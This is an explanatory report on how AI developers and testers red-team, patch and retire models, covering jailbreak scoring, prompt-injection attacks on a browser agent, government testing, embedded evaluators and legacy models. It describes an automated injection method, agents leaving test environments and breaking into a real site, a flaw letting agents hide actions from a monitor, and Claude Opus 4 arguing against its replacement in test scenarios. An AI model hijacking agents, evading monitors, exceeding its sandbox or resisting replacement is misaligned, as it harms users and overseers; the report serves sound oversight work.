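Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had discovered it that month, when no other tool could, attackers would have gained a great deal and the jailbreak would have received a high rating. Today, the capability gain would be zero because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell. A zero on this axis makes the overall rating CJS-0, so the rating for the same output can drop from severe to informational without any change in the model.

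This is a sensible way to decide whether a jailbreak calls for an emergency response, since a government gains little by shutting down one model if attackers can get the same help from another. It works less well for judging safeguards, because if a competitor released an equally capable model without safeguards, many jailbreaks of Fable would drop to a lower level even though Fable's classifiers had not improved.

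The rule about zero also creates a problem for narrow reports. According to Anthropic, weaker models could match everything in Amazon's findings, so the bypass would apparently rate CJS-0. Scoring would end before anyone considered breadth, even if the same technique also worked on much harder code. Reviewers could avoid this by trying the technique on difficult tasks before scoring it, but the draft does not require them to.

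Anthropic first proposed the four axes in its redeployment post. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) called that post probably one of the year's more consequential on AI safety and urged security practitioners to pay attention to the scale. Anthropic asked industry, academia and government for criticism, but it still describes the scale as an early draft on its page and appears not to have published a revision.

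Anthropic also promised to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and to create a team that monitors the main reporting channels around the clock. It said it would give government testers the new safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks. Fixes as well as new models could then be tested independently, although Anthropic did not promise to publish the results.

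### When a safeguard becomes narrower

On 7 August, by contrast, Anthropic announced that it was loosening another of Fable's classifiers. It had launched Fable with almost all biology requests blocked, because its assessments showed that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update reduced biology fallbacks, in which a less capable model answers instead, by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Fable could now answer many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5.

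To make the change, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's list of permitted and restricted topics with advice from internal and outside experts, then retrained the classifier. It also verified that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful requests and on research that could be used for both good and harm.

The 85% figure measures convenience and contains almost no information about safety. Suppose the old classifier caused 10,000 fallbacks a day, of which 10 involved harmful requests. If the new one caused 1,500, fallbacks would have fallen by 85% whether it still caught all 10 harmful requests or only five. To tell these cases apart, testers have to give both classifiers a large set of harmful requests and compare how many each one misses.

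They also need to attack the new classifier, because narrowing it gives attackers new opportunities. Disguising a dangerous request as a medical question gains an attacker little when the classifier blocks nearly all biology, but is more likely to work once the classifier allows medical questions. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't include an attack success rate, the number of harmful requests missed, or findings from outside red teamers. The company says its classifiers must withstand jailbreaks and that this takes further research and testing, so it may well have tested the new version against attacks before releasing it. But it published less evidence when it loosened this safeguard against biological weapons than when it tightened an earlier one to stop a bypass. By Anthropic's own account, that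 bypass gave attackers nothing new.

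## What do red teams do between launches?

Between launches, some developers run automated attacks on their released products, give government testers continuing access or pay outsiders who find jailbreaks. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. None of the main programmes publishes all the information outsiders would need to judge it: how many serious weaknesses it found, how quickly the developer fixed them, whether anyone attacked the fixes, and whether the testers had the version that customers were using.

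### Automated attacks on a browser agent

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. In its agent mode, a model reads pages, clicks and types for the user, so it can meet a prompt injection in any email, shared document or web page it opens. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company searches for such attacks with another language model, which it trained by reinforcement learning:

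1. The attacking model drafts an injection meant to make the agent do something harmful, such as sending an email or moving money.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on a task in which it encounters the injection, then returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacking model uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before committing to a final attack.
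4. Training on its successes and failures makes it better at finding attacks.

OpenAI's own attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show users. Earlier automated red teaming had mostly produced simple failures, such as a single unwanted action, but this attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

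OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against this attacker, focusing on attacks that still work on the current version. The records also show weaknesses in monitoring and in the agent's safety instructions. In December 2025, after the attacker found a new class of injections, OpenAI gave all Atlas users a retrained model and strengthened the safeguards around it. The company can also imitate techniques from real attacks and put them through the same process.

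The attacker evidently adds something, because it found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. But OpenAI did not publish its success rates, how many strategies it found or how long repairs took, and did not compare the agent before and after the update. It had compared ChatGPT Agent, an earlier product that also browses the web, with its predecessor, Operator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the model ignored hostile instructions in 95% of cases drawn from red teaming, against 89% for the best version of Operator. On two tests of data theft it did worse, resisting 78% and 67% of attacks where Operator had resisted 80% and 75%. These tests covered the model without its surrounding safeguards. Similar figures for Atlas would have shown whether the December update helped and whether it made anything worse.

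An agent trained against one attacker may learn to resist only that attacker's methods. For example, Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks nearly always broke a model trained to resist known attacks. OpenAI's attacker keeps learning, which should reduce this problem. But a convincing test would use people or programs that had no part in the agent's training. OpenAI doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully "solved".

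Google DeepMind has a comparable programme for Gemini. Its 2025 paper *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a set of adaptive attacks that runs continuously against past, current and future versions of the model. Testing past versions alongside new ones makes a regression easier to spot. OpenAI's account of Atlas describes attacks only on the current agent.

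### Government testers

CAISI, the US government's testing body, used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released product in July 2025. It found two previously unknown software vulnerabilities, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). CAISI at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. (CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this misjudgement to OpenAI's engineers instead.) CAISI then combined the vulnerabilities with hostile text that hijacked the agent. Under certain circumstances, this combination would have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to.

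The full attack worked about half the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker who targeted four users would have about a 94% chance of succeeding against at least one.

OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. That is fast, but it is weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI fixes jailbreaks, because a jailbreak technique can come back in new wording, while a fault in ordinary software usually has a definite repair. In its account, OpenAI also doesn't mention anyone attacking the repaired system.

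AISI, CAISI's British counterpart, spent longer on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It started in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, because OpenAI chose not to tie the work to one launch. AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

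OpenAI responded by changing the products, correcting how it enforced its policies and retraining some classifiers. Several faults were in the product configuration, which meant harmful material could enter or leave without triggering moderation. Testers with access to only the model or only a classifier would have missed these faults.

OpenAI reports that AISI considered the full system substantially stronger after the fixes. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI had switched off bans for AISI, but an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing. Because the same team returned after each fix, this is better evidence of progress than a single test, although OpenAI again published no times. The finding can't be extended to other subjects, since AISI found universal jailbreaks for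 cybersecurity in every round of its work on GPT-5.6 Sol a year later.

Anthropic gave both institutes access to its classifiers and to Claude at different stages of development. CyberScoop reports that government testers found several prompt injection attacks and a universal jailbreak that evaded standard detection. The jailbreak was serious enough that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching them. The article doesn't say how long the restructuring took or give the results of a retest.

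### Interruptions in 2026

Two testing organizations stopped some cybersecurity evaluations in the summer of 2026 after models acted outside the intended test environment. OpenAI (2026) describes these incidents, which were separate from the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

AISI began an evaluation on 25 July in which agents had to break into simulated networks. It allowed them to use the internet, as a human attacker would, and switched off the cybersecurity classifiers to measure the models' underlying ability. The instructions named the permitted targets but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI later identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which among other things registered accounts with outside services and reused an access token that another lab's agent had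 left in public. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and AISI stopped the related evaluations and contained the activity within about an hour.

The other incident involved Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI. Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, and a model broke into the real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular paused the evaluations and began repairing its test environment.

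OpenAI promised to review how it approves internet access and lowered safeguards in outside tests, and to agree on clearer rules for monitoring, stopping and reporting. Tighter isolation should prevent accidents like Irregular's. But it may also make tests less realistic, and AISI had allowed internet access for realism.

A developer can still update its models while such evaluations are paused, and outsiders learn less about what the new versions can do. The AISI evaluation ran with the classifiers off, so it measured the model's abilities, not the protection customers had. Testers could still look for jailbreaks in the ordinary product during a pause.

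### Bounties and competitions

Bounties and competitions bring in people whom a developer or government would never have hired. They differ a good deal in what they reward.

| Programme | Scope | Who can take part | Payment | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bounty on its prototype classifiers | One jailbreak for ten forbidden questions | 405 people whom it invited | Up to $15,000 | Nobody succeeded on all ten |
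| Anthropic's later bounty on weapons safeguards | Universal jailbreaks | Outside researchers | $1,500 to $26,000 | No complete success against the two-stage classifiers |
| OpenAI's bounty on ChatGPT Agent | One jailbreak strategy for a "ladder" of biology tasks | Researchers it invites or selects from applicants | $25,000 for the first complete success | Apparently none |
| AISI and Gray Swan's competition | Models from many companies | The public | Cash prizes | How well each model resisted attack |

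Participants in OpenAI's bounty attacked the product that customers used, looking for jailbreaks that still worked after deployment. Their reports go to a team that also monitors social media and production traffic. OpenAI says this team may reproduce a jailbreak, confirm that the safeguards missed it, patch the safeguards, update the safety tests and decide whether the model needs retraining. OpenAI's call for applicants put findings under a non-disclosure agreement. This keeps working attacks away from criminals, but outsiders can't tell whether nobody won or OpenAI fixed the winning jailbreak without announcing it.

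All three bounties in the table pay for universal jailbreaks. Someone who finds a narrow jailbreak has less reason to report it, even though Amazon's narrow bypass of Fable 5 was enough to take two models offline. Anthropic has since opened a reporting channel for bypasses of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards.

Competitions produce more public information because the organizers usually want to compare companies. But the organizers choose the models and the setting at the start, and a developer may have changed the model and its safeguards by the time the results appear.

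A third party that runs a bounty can track a weakness from one model to the next. When 0DIN tried its collection of known jailbreaks on Fable 5, this was in effect an outside regression test. Developers could do the same with their own bounties by rerunning every finding they paid for on each new version and publishing how many still work.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers have usually examined a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive or undermine their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late to catch some dangers. The Hugging Face attack, for example, arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators would work inside a company with access like an employee's, so they could watch training, read internal records and question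 staff.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already tried testing on a schedule. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of what the companies release, and tentatively planned another for late 2026. Participants did not have to approve the final report, but they could redact their own information or withdraw without the public finding out. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies.

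In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Six days after Amodei's pledge, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, the consulting company Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the first partnership. Its work will include red teaming models, testing safeguards and assessing whether models follow their developers' intentions. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, but Anthropic said that many details were still being worked out.

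Accenture's independence is doubtful. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for evaluators that have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture does not meet that standard, because Anthropic had named it a strategic partner nine months earlier in a deal to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic is also paying for the evaluation directly, though it says that funding should eventually come from governments or a common pool. The Accenture deal is not exclusive. Anthropic was negotiating with METR, which would use its own money, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes the company as promising to name more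 evaluators "in the coming weeks".

OpenAI had tried a smaller version before Altman's pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers were not free to disclose that it had done so. Their findings described the system as it stood by 21 July, and OpenAI was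 already expanding it during the review.

A larger programme followed on 16 November, when OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The details below come from the assessors' announcements and OpenAI's post, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
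|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, another test of its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks on site |
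| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal activity during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

This is less than Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for security or commercial reasons. In an NPR report reposted by Head Topics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. An ordinary employee can read those messages and choose which colleagues to speak to. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that assessors may ask to speak to other staff.

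The publication terms are better than in the summer pilot, at least for Apollo. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo may explain publicly what limited its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thinks OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's pledge, but he welcomes the programme and considers all four assessors good choices.

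OpenAI's first assessments under the programme focus on models during training and internal use. They could reveal dangerous behaviour before a model reaches the public, but nobody has assigned the four assessors to check whether a recent change to ChatGPT reopened an old jailbreak.

### How strong is the public record?

AISI's work on biology has the best record on retesting, and CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent has the best record on speed. Gaps in the table reflect missing evidence and don't show that a programme has failed, because a programme that publishes little may still be finding and fixing many problems.

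| Programme | Most serious published find | Time to fix | Did testers attack the fix? | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated attacker | A new class of prompt injections against Atlas | Not published | Training continues, but without published results | The browser agent, in a simulator |
| CAISI with OpenAI | Takeover of a user's agent session, with about 50% success | One business day | Not reported | The released product |
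| AISI with OpenAI, on biology | Universal jailbreaks of the monitoring system | Not published | Yes, repeatedly | Prototypes and the full product |
| CAISI and AISI with Anthropic | A universal jailbreak that forced a redesign | Not published | Not reported | Models at several stages, and classifiers |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | A way for agents to avoid monitoring | Not published | No | The internal monitoring system as of 21 July 2026 |

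Developers could fill many of these gaps without helping attackers. For each serious flaw that testers find, they could publish when it was reported, when it was fixed, which version testers attacked afterwards and how many attempts the testers made. OpenAI has already disclosed how long it took to fix the weakness CAISI exploited, while describing the method only vaguely, so developers can publish the dates and still keep techniques secret.

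## Who keeps older models safe?

Google DeepMind attacks past versions of Gemini as well as the current one. This makes sense because many old models are still in use, and a new jailbreak could work on any of them. As of 3 December 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed 18 models in service, 13 of which had a newer version in the same product line.

A legacy model is an older model still in service after a successor has replaced it as the main product. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for models that no longer receive updates, and applies it to none of its 18 models. It calls 16 of them active, including Claude Opus 4.6, which has had four successors. The other two are deprecated: they still work, but Anthropic no longer recommends them. OpenAI's *Deprecations* defined "legacy" the same way in August 2026, but by November OpenAI had reduced its list to three states: active, deprecated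 and shut down. Neither definition specifies whether "updates" means only new weights or also changes to the safety classifiers around the model.

The table's last column is an inference from how the parts of a deployed system fit together.

| Stage | Meaning | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Current | The main product | Everything |
| Legacy | Customers can still choose it, but a successor has taken its place | Classifiers, routing, account rules and the system prompt in the developer's own apps; usually not the weights |
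| Deprecated | The developer has announced its withdrawal, usually with a date | The same, and it can bring the date forward |
| Retired | Ordinary requests fail | Little needs protecting, apart from any special access that continues |
| Reinstated | Back in service after a withdrawal | The same as for a legacy model, with a chance to test before the return |
| Open weights | Anyone can download and run it | Only the developer's own service and future releases |

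A model can remain available after its developer deprecates or retires it. Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview on 9 June 2026, the day it released Mythos 5, but has not set a retirement date. Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's managed version of Claude follow their own retirement schedules, so they can keep offering a model that Anthropic has retired. OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep running a model after its shutdown date.

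### GPT-4o's return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Paying customers protested, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. That warmth was closely related to the model's known sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes its style as "people-pleasing", and OpenAI had rolled back an especially sycophantic update in April 2025.

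OpenAI had also just reported in the GPT-5 system card that GPT-4o was more sycophantic than its replacement. When the company explained GPT-4o's return in 2026, it cited user feedback and mentioned no new safety tests. It may have run some, but it had only a day to do any red teaming.

Repeating the old tests would probably have added little, because GPT-4o had been in service until GPT-5 replaced it. The bigger change was in who used it. Many people had previously used GPT-4o by default, but after its return its users were subscribers who had chosen it over a newer model, and some were strongly attached to it. A test for emotional dependence would have been more relevant to them than another search for ways to extract weapons advice.

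OpenAI next added a safeguard around the model. On 2 September, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, "regardless of which model a person first selected" (quoted in Reece, 2025). Later that month, OpenAI began testing the router that would do this. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that it worked message by message and that any switch of model was temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that the router covered emotional subjects in general, not just acute distress, and that users could discover a switch only by asking ChatGPT.

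The router protected GPT-4o users without changing GPT-4o's weights. But a system that classifies messages individually can miss some. If it recognized 90% of messages that showed distress, and each classification were independent, someone who sent ten such messages would have a 65% chance of getting at least one answer from GPT-4o. A delusion might also develop through messages that each look harmless.

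On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Its stated reasons were that newer models now had more of the qualities people liked and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not cite safety. OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers, so the 0.1% understates its popularity among people who could select it. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.1% of that number would be 500,000 people.

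Users started petitions to bring GPT-4o back, and some called it a best friend, according to Quartz (2026), but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. Business and education customers kept the model until 3 April in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

### One model, several end dates

Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, the programming interface they build their own products on. OpenAI often retires a model from ChatGPT and from the API at different times.

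| Model | End in ChatGPT | End in the API |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 27 June 2026 | 14 July 2025 |
| GPT-4o | 13 February 2026, or 3 April in some custom GPTs | 14 January 2027 for the last dated text snapshots |
| GPT-5.1 | 11 March 2026 | 1 April 2027 |
| o3 | 26 August 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 October 2026 | None announced by 18 November 2026 |

Unlike the others, GPT-4.5 left the API first. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026) notes that paying users could still select it in ChatGPT almost a year later.

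The availability of GPT-5.5 varies even more between products. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and the programming agent Codex. The Codex withdrawal applied to people who signed in through a subscription, while developers could still use the model through the API, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*. GPT-5.5 also remains in Rosalind, OpenAI's service for life scientists. When OpenAI released a GPT-6 version of Rosalind for approved research customers on 30 October, another tier, Rosalind Discovery, stayed on 5.5. These details about Rosalind come from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of OpenAI's own notes.

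The same model can have different safeguards in different products. Turley described the emotional router as part of ChatGPT, so a companion app that uses GPT-4o through the API probably lacks it unless the app's maker has built something similar. If so, the safeguard OpenAI added for GPT-4o's most attached users disappeared when GPT-4o was removed from ChatGPT, while other companies could still use the model for another 11 months.

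OpenAI announced the final API shutdown of GPT-4o three months ahead, on 14 October 2026. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. The entry for GPT-4o gives no reason for the shorter notice.

### When another model takes over

Some people use a second model without choosing it. When one of Claude Fable 5's classifiers flags a request, Anthropic's system passes it to a less capable model, called the fallback. The classifier only routes the request, so the fallback's own refusals and any classifiers around it determine whether the user receives a harmful answer.

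Let c be the share of harmful requests that the first model's classifier catches, f the chance that the first model answers one it missed, and b the chance that the fallback answers one it receives. Then:

share answered = (1 − c) × f + c × b

Suppose c is 99%, f is 50% and b is 5%. The system then answers about 5.5% of harmful requests, and nine out of ten of those answers come from the fallback. Improving the classifier to 99.9% lowers the total only to about 5.0%, while improving the fallback so that it answers 1% of the harmful requests it receives lowers the total to about 1.5%. A red team that counted the safeguards as successful whenever the classifier triggered would miss most of the harmful answers.

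The formula treats all harmful answers as equally dangerous, but Anthropic argues that they aren't. It says Claude Opus 5, which receives Fable's blocked biology requests, can't help a malicious user as much as Fable can. This is a good argument where the two models differ greatly in ability, but the gap varies by subject. Opus 4.8, the fallback at the time, could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report on Fable, so there was apparently no gap in that case.

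The gap also changes when the developer replaces the fallback. Opus 5 can't have been the biology fallback when Fable launched in June, because Anthropic didn't release it until late July. A newer fallback may refuse more reliably, but it may also have more knowledge, so the developer needs to test the pair again. Anthropic's August announcement did not describe Opus 5's biology safeguards or report any tests of them. The safeguards evidently exist, since a separate Anthropic programme offers vetted life scientists more permissive ones on several models, including Opus.

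Anthropic sells Opus 5, the fallback model, directly, so an attacker can exploit its weaknesses without triggering Fable's classifier. Handing a request over to Opus 5 adds more risk for ordinary users, who may not expect a different model's judgement in the middle of a conversation.

ChatGPT also switches models when a subscriber reaches a usage limit. In March 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for GPT-5.4 Thinking, although users could not select the mini model. Tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking alone would not cover the answers subscribers received after reaching the limit.

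### Do fixes reach older models?

ChatGPT's emotional router is the clearest example of a new safeguard that covered an older model. Safeguards tied to accounts, such as bans or OpenAI's age prediction for users under 18, can also work whichever model a person selects.

Improvements to a model's own behaviour spread less evenly. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to make it more concise and less flattering. Free users received the new version. For Plus and Pro subscribers, OpenAI updated only the model that takes over after they reach their usage limit, and didn't change their main GPT-6 model. A subscriber could therefore get less flattery after reaching the limit than before reaching it. OpenAI may have had good reasons, since the two models may have differed in how much they flattered people before the update. But an announcement that "GPT-6" has improved can be true for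 some users and not others.

Classifier updates are harder to follow. A classifier that reads only text can, in principle, screen requests to any model, so extending a fix to an older model may take little more than switching the classifier on and measuring false positives. The newest design that Cunningham and colleagues describe is harder to reuse because its first check reads numbers that the main model computes as it works, and different models represent the same request with different numbers. Anthropic would have to train and test a separate check for each older model.

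Many more of the jailbreaks known to the bounty programme 0DIN worked on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 than on Fable 5. Anthropic still lists all three models as active. This is indirect evidence that Anthropic hasn't extended every defence from Fable to the other two, because the gap would probably be smaller if it had. But the counts don't show how much of the gap comes from classifiers and how much from the models' own training, or how many of the jailbreaks Anthropic has since blocked.

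A developer could show whether older models receive a fix by naming the models it covers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's retirement pages list replacement models and end dates, but not which classifier versions protect the models still in service.

Customers who rely on separate filters face the same problem, because developers retire filters too. OpenAI withdrew its text classifier, text-moderation, in October 2025 and told customers to move to a newer one. A business that had tested its product with the old filter and then switched was left with an untested combination of model and filter, even if it kept the same model.

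### How long should an old model stay?

Cost is the main reason developers give for retiring models. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to their number. The amount of safety testing probably grows in a similar way. For example, running a 10,000-prompt regression test on all 18 of Anthropic's models would take 180,000 prompts.

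If the developer no longer updates a model's weights, retiring the model is also the only complete fix for a weakness in them. Attackers have had longer to study an old model, and they can share what they find. Age reduces some dangers, because a model from 2024 can give less expert help with hacking than a current one, but it does little to reduce the danger of emotional dependence, which a model can foster without expert knowledge.

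But retiring a model is also an update for the users who have to move to another one. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations with its Instant version continued on GPT-5.3 Instant, which had done worse than its own predecessor on self-harm tests. Custom GPTs built on retired models also switched automatically, so they now run on models their instructions weren't written for.

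Businesses have to test the replacement themselves. OpenAI advises them to run representative requests on both models and compare the outputs, speed and cost. This advice would be more useful for safety if it included harmful requests, because a shop's representative requests contain very few of them. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, where customers could store and run such tests, to close on 30 November 2026, 11 days before the original GPT-5 was due to leave the API. Customers had to move their tests to another service while replacing the model.

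Once a developer retires an older model, outside researchers can no longer compare it with its successor to find out whether an update fixed a jailbreak technique, and only the developer can still run that test.

Anthropic gives two more arguments against retirement. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue against its replacement by ethical means, but behaved in worrying ways when the scenario left it no other option. The company suggests that treating retired models better might reduce such behaviour. It also thinks retirement might affect the models' own welfare, but calls this its most speculative concern.

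In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expresses, but did not commit to acting on them. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz called these excellent first steps, beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies, and asked for practical ways to keep old models accessible.

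Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. All paying users of its Claude app can still select the model, and others can request API access, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company has not promised to do this for other models. Its post attributes the decision to the model's character and popularity but doesn't describe the model's current safeguards. Anthropic released Opus 3 in March 2024, before it introduced the classifiers described earlier, so the model's original tests don't measure how it performs with today's safeguards.

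Preserving a model's weights allows a developer to bring it back later, but the reinstated model would run with new classifiers, new tools and perhaps a new system prompt. Testers would need to attack that combination before the model is released again. Access by request is the safer way to meet researchers' needs, since a few hundred known users are easier to monitor than the public. Such access doesn't help people who simply miss a model, and for a model like GPT-4o, they are the group most likely to be harmed by its return.

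### Models that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model can't enforce a retirement date. It can stop distributing the files and shut down its own service, but people who have already downloaded the model can run it indefinitely, copy it and remove its refusals. A new classifier protects only users who install it or whose hosting company installs it for them.

Fresh automated attacks succeeded less often against Google's Gemma 4 than against Gemma 3, but copies of Gemma 3 on people's own computers don't benefit from any improvement in Google's safety training. An attacker who finds Gemma 4 too resistant can go back to the older model. Red teaming an open-weight model after release can still warn its users and help the developer train the next version, but only testing before release can stop a dangerous version from spreading.

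## When do developers' own rules require a new test?

Developers of closed models decide for themselves when to retest them, except where the law requires it. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting their models' most severe risks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023.

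These frameworks deal with catastrophes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI published that version on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began rolling out the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The framework did not cover an update that made a chatbot flatter its users without making it better at biology, hacking or AI research.

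### Anthropic and OpenAI

The table compares OpenAI's framework with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Does a gain in capability trigger reassessment? | Yes, if a public model is "significantly more capable" than all those already analysed | Yes, including updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" |
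| Does training compute? | No | No |
| Does elapsed time? | Yes, with a Risk Report "every 3-6 months" | No |
| Do new deployment conditions? | Not by themselves | Yes, if a "significant change" makes an existing report out of date |
| Does an incident? | No set trigger, but the next Risk Report must cover noteworthy lapses | Yes, if there is "reasonable evidence" that safeguards are failing |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of its internal Safety Advisory Group |
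| Does it cover safeguards too? | Yes, each Risk Report discusses how effective they are | Yes, for models above a danger threshold |
| What does the company publish? | Risk Reports, with some redactions | Test results and reasoning for "major deployments" |

When one of the triggers in Anthropic's policy is met, the company must publish an analysis, but it doesn't always have to red-team the model again. A Risk Report must include test results for each model it covers, but the policy doesn't limit how old those results can be, and Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together. The policy's main strength is that each report must cover every publicly deployed model, including those that newer models have replaced.

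A weakened safeguard might still not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months. Each report describes Anthropic's models and safeguards as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so it can omit a change made the next day. The following report may not come out for another six months.

OpenAI's framework applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a danger threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already addresses the risks. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI runs automated capability tests on every covered model before deployment. It tests a version that almost never refuses, because it wants to know what an attacker could obtain after getting past the safeguards. This is a sensible way to measure danger, but an update that weakened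 a model's refusals could get the same scores as the previous version.

A model that reaches OpenAI's High capability threshold also needs a review of its safeguards. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards and suggests that most deployments may need little stress-testing beyond what it has already done. Relying on earlier tests is more reasonable for a classifier that reads only text than for a model's own refusals, which can change whenever its weights change.

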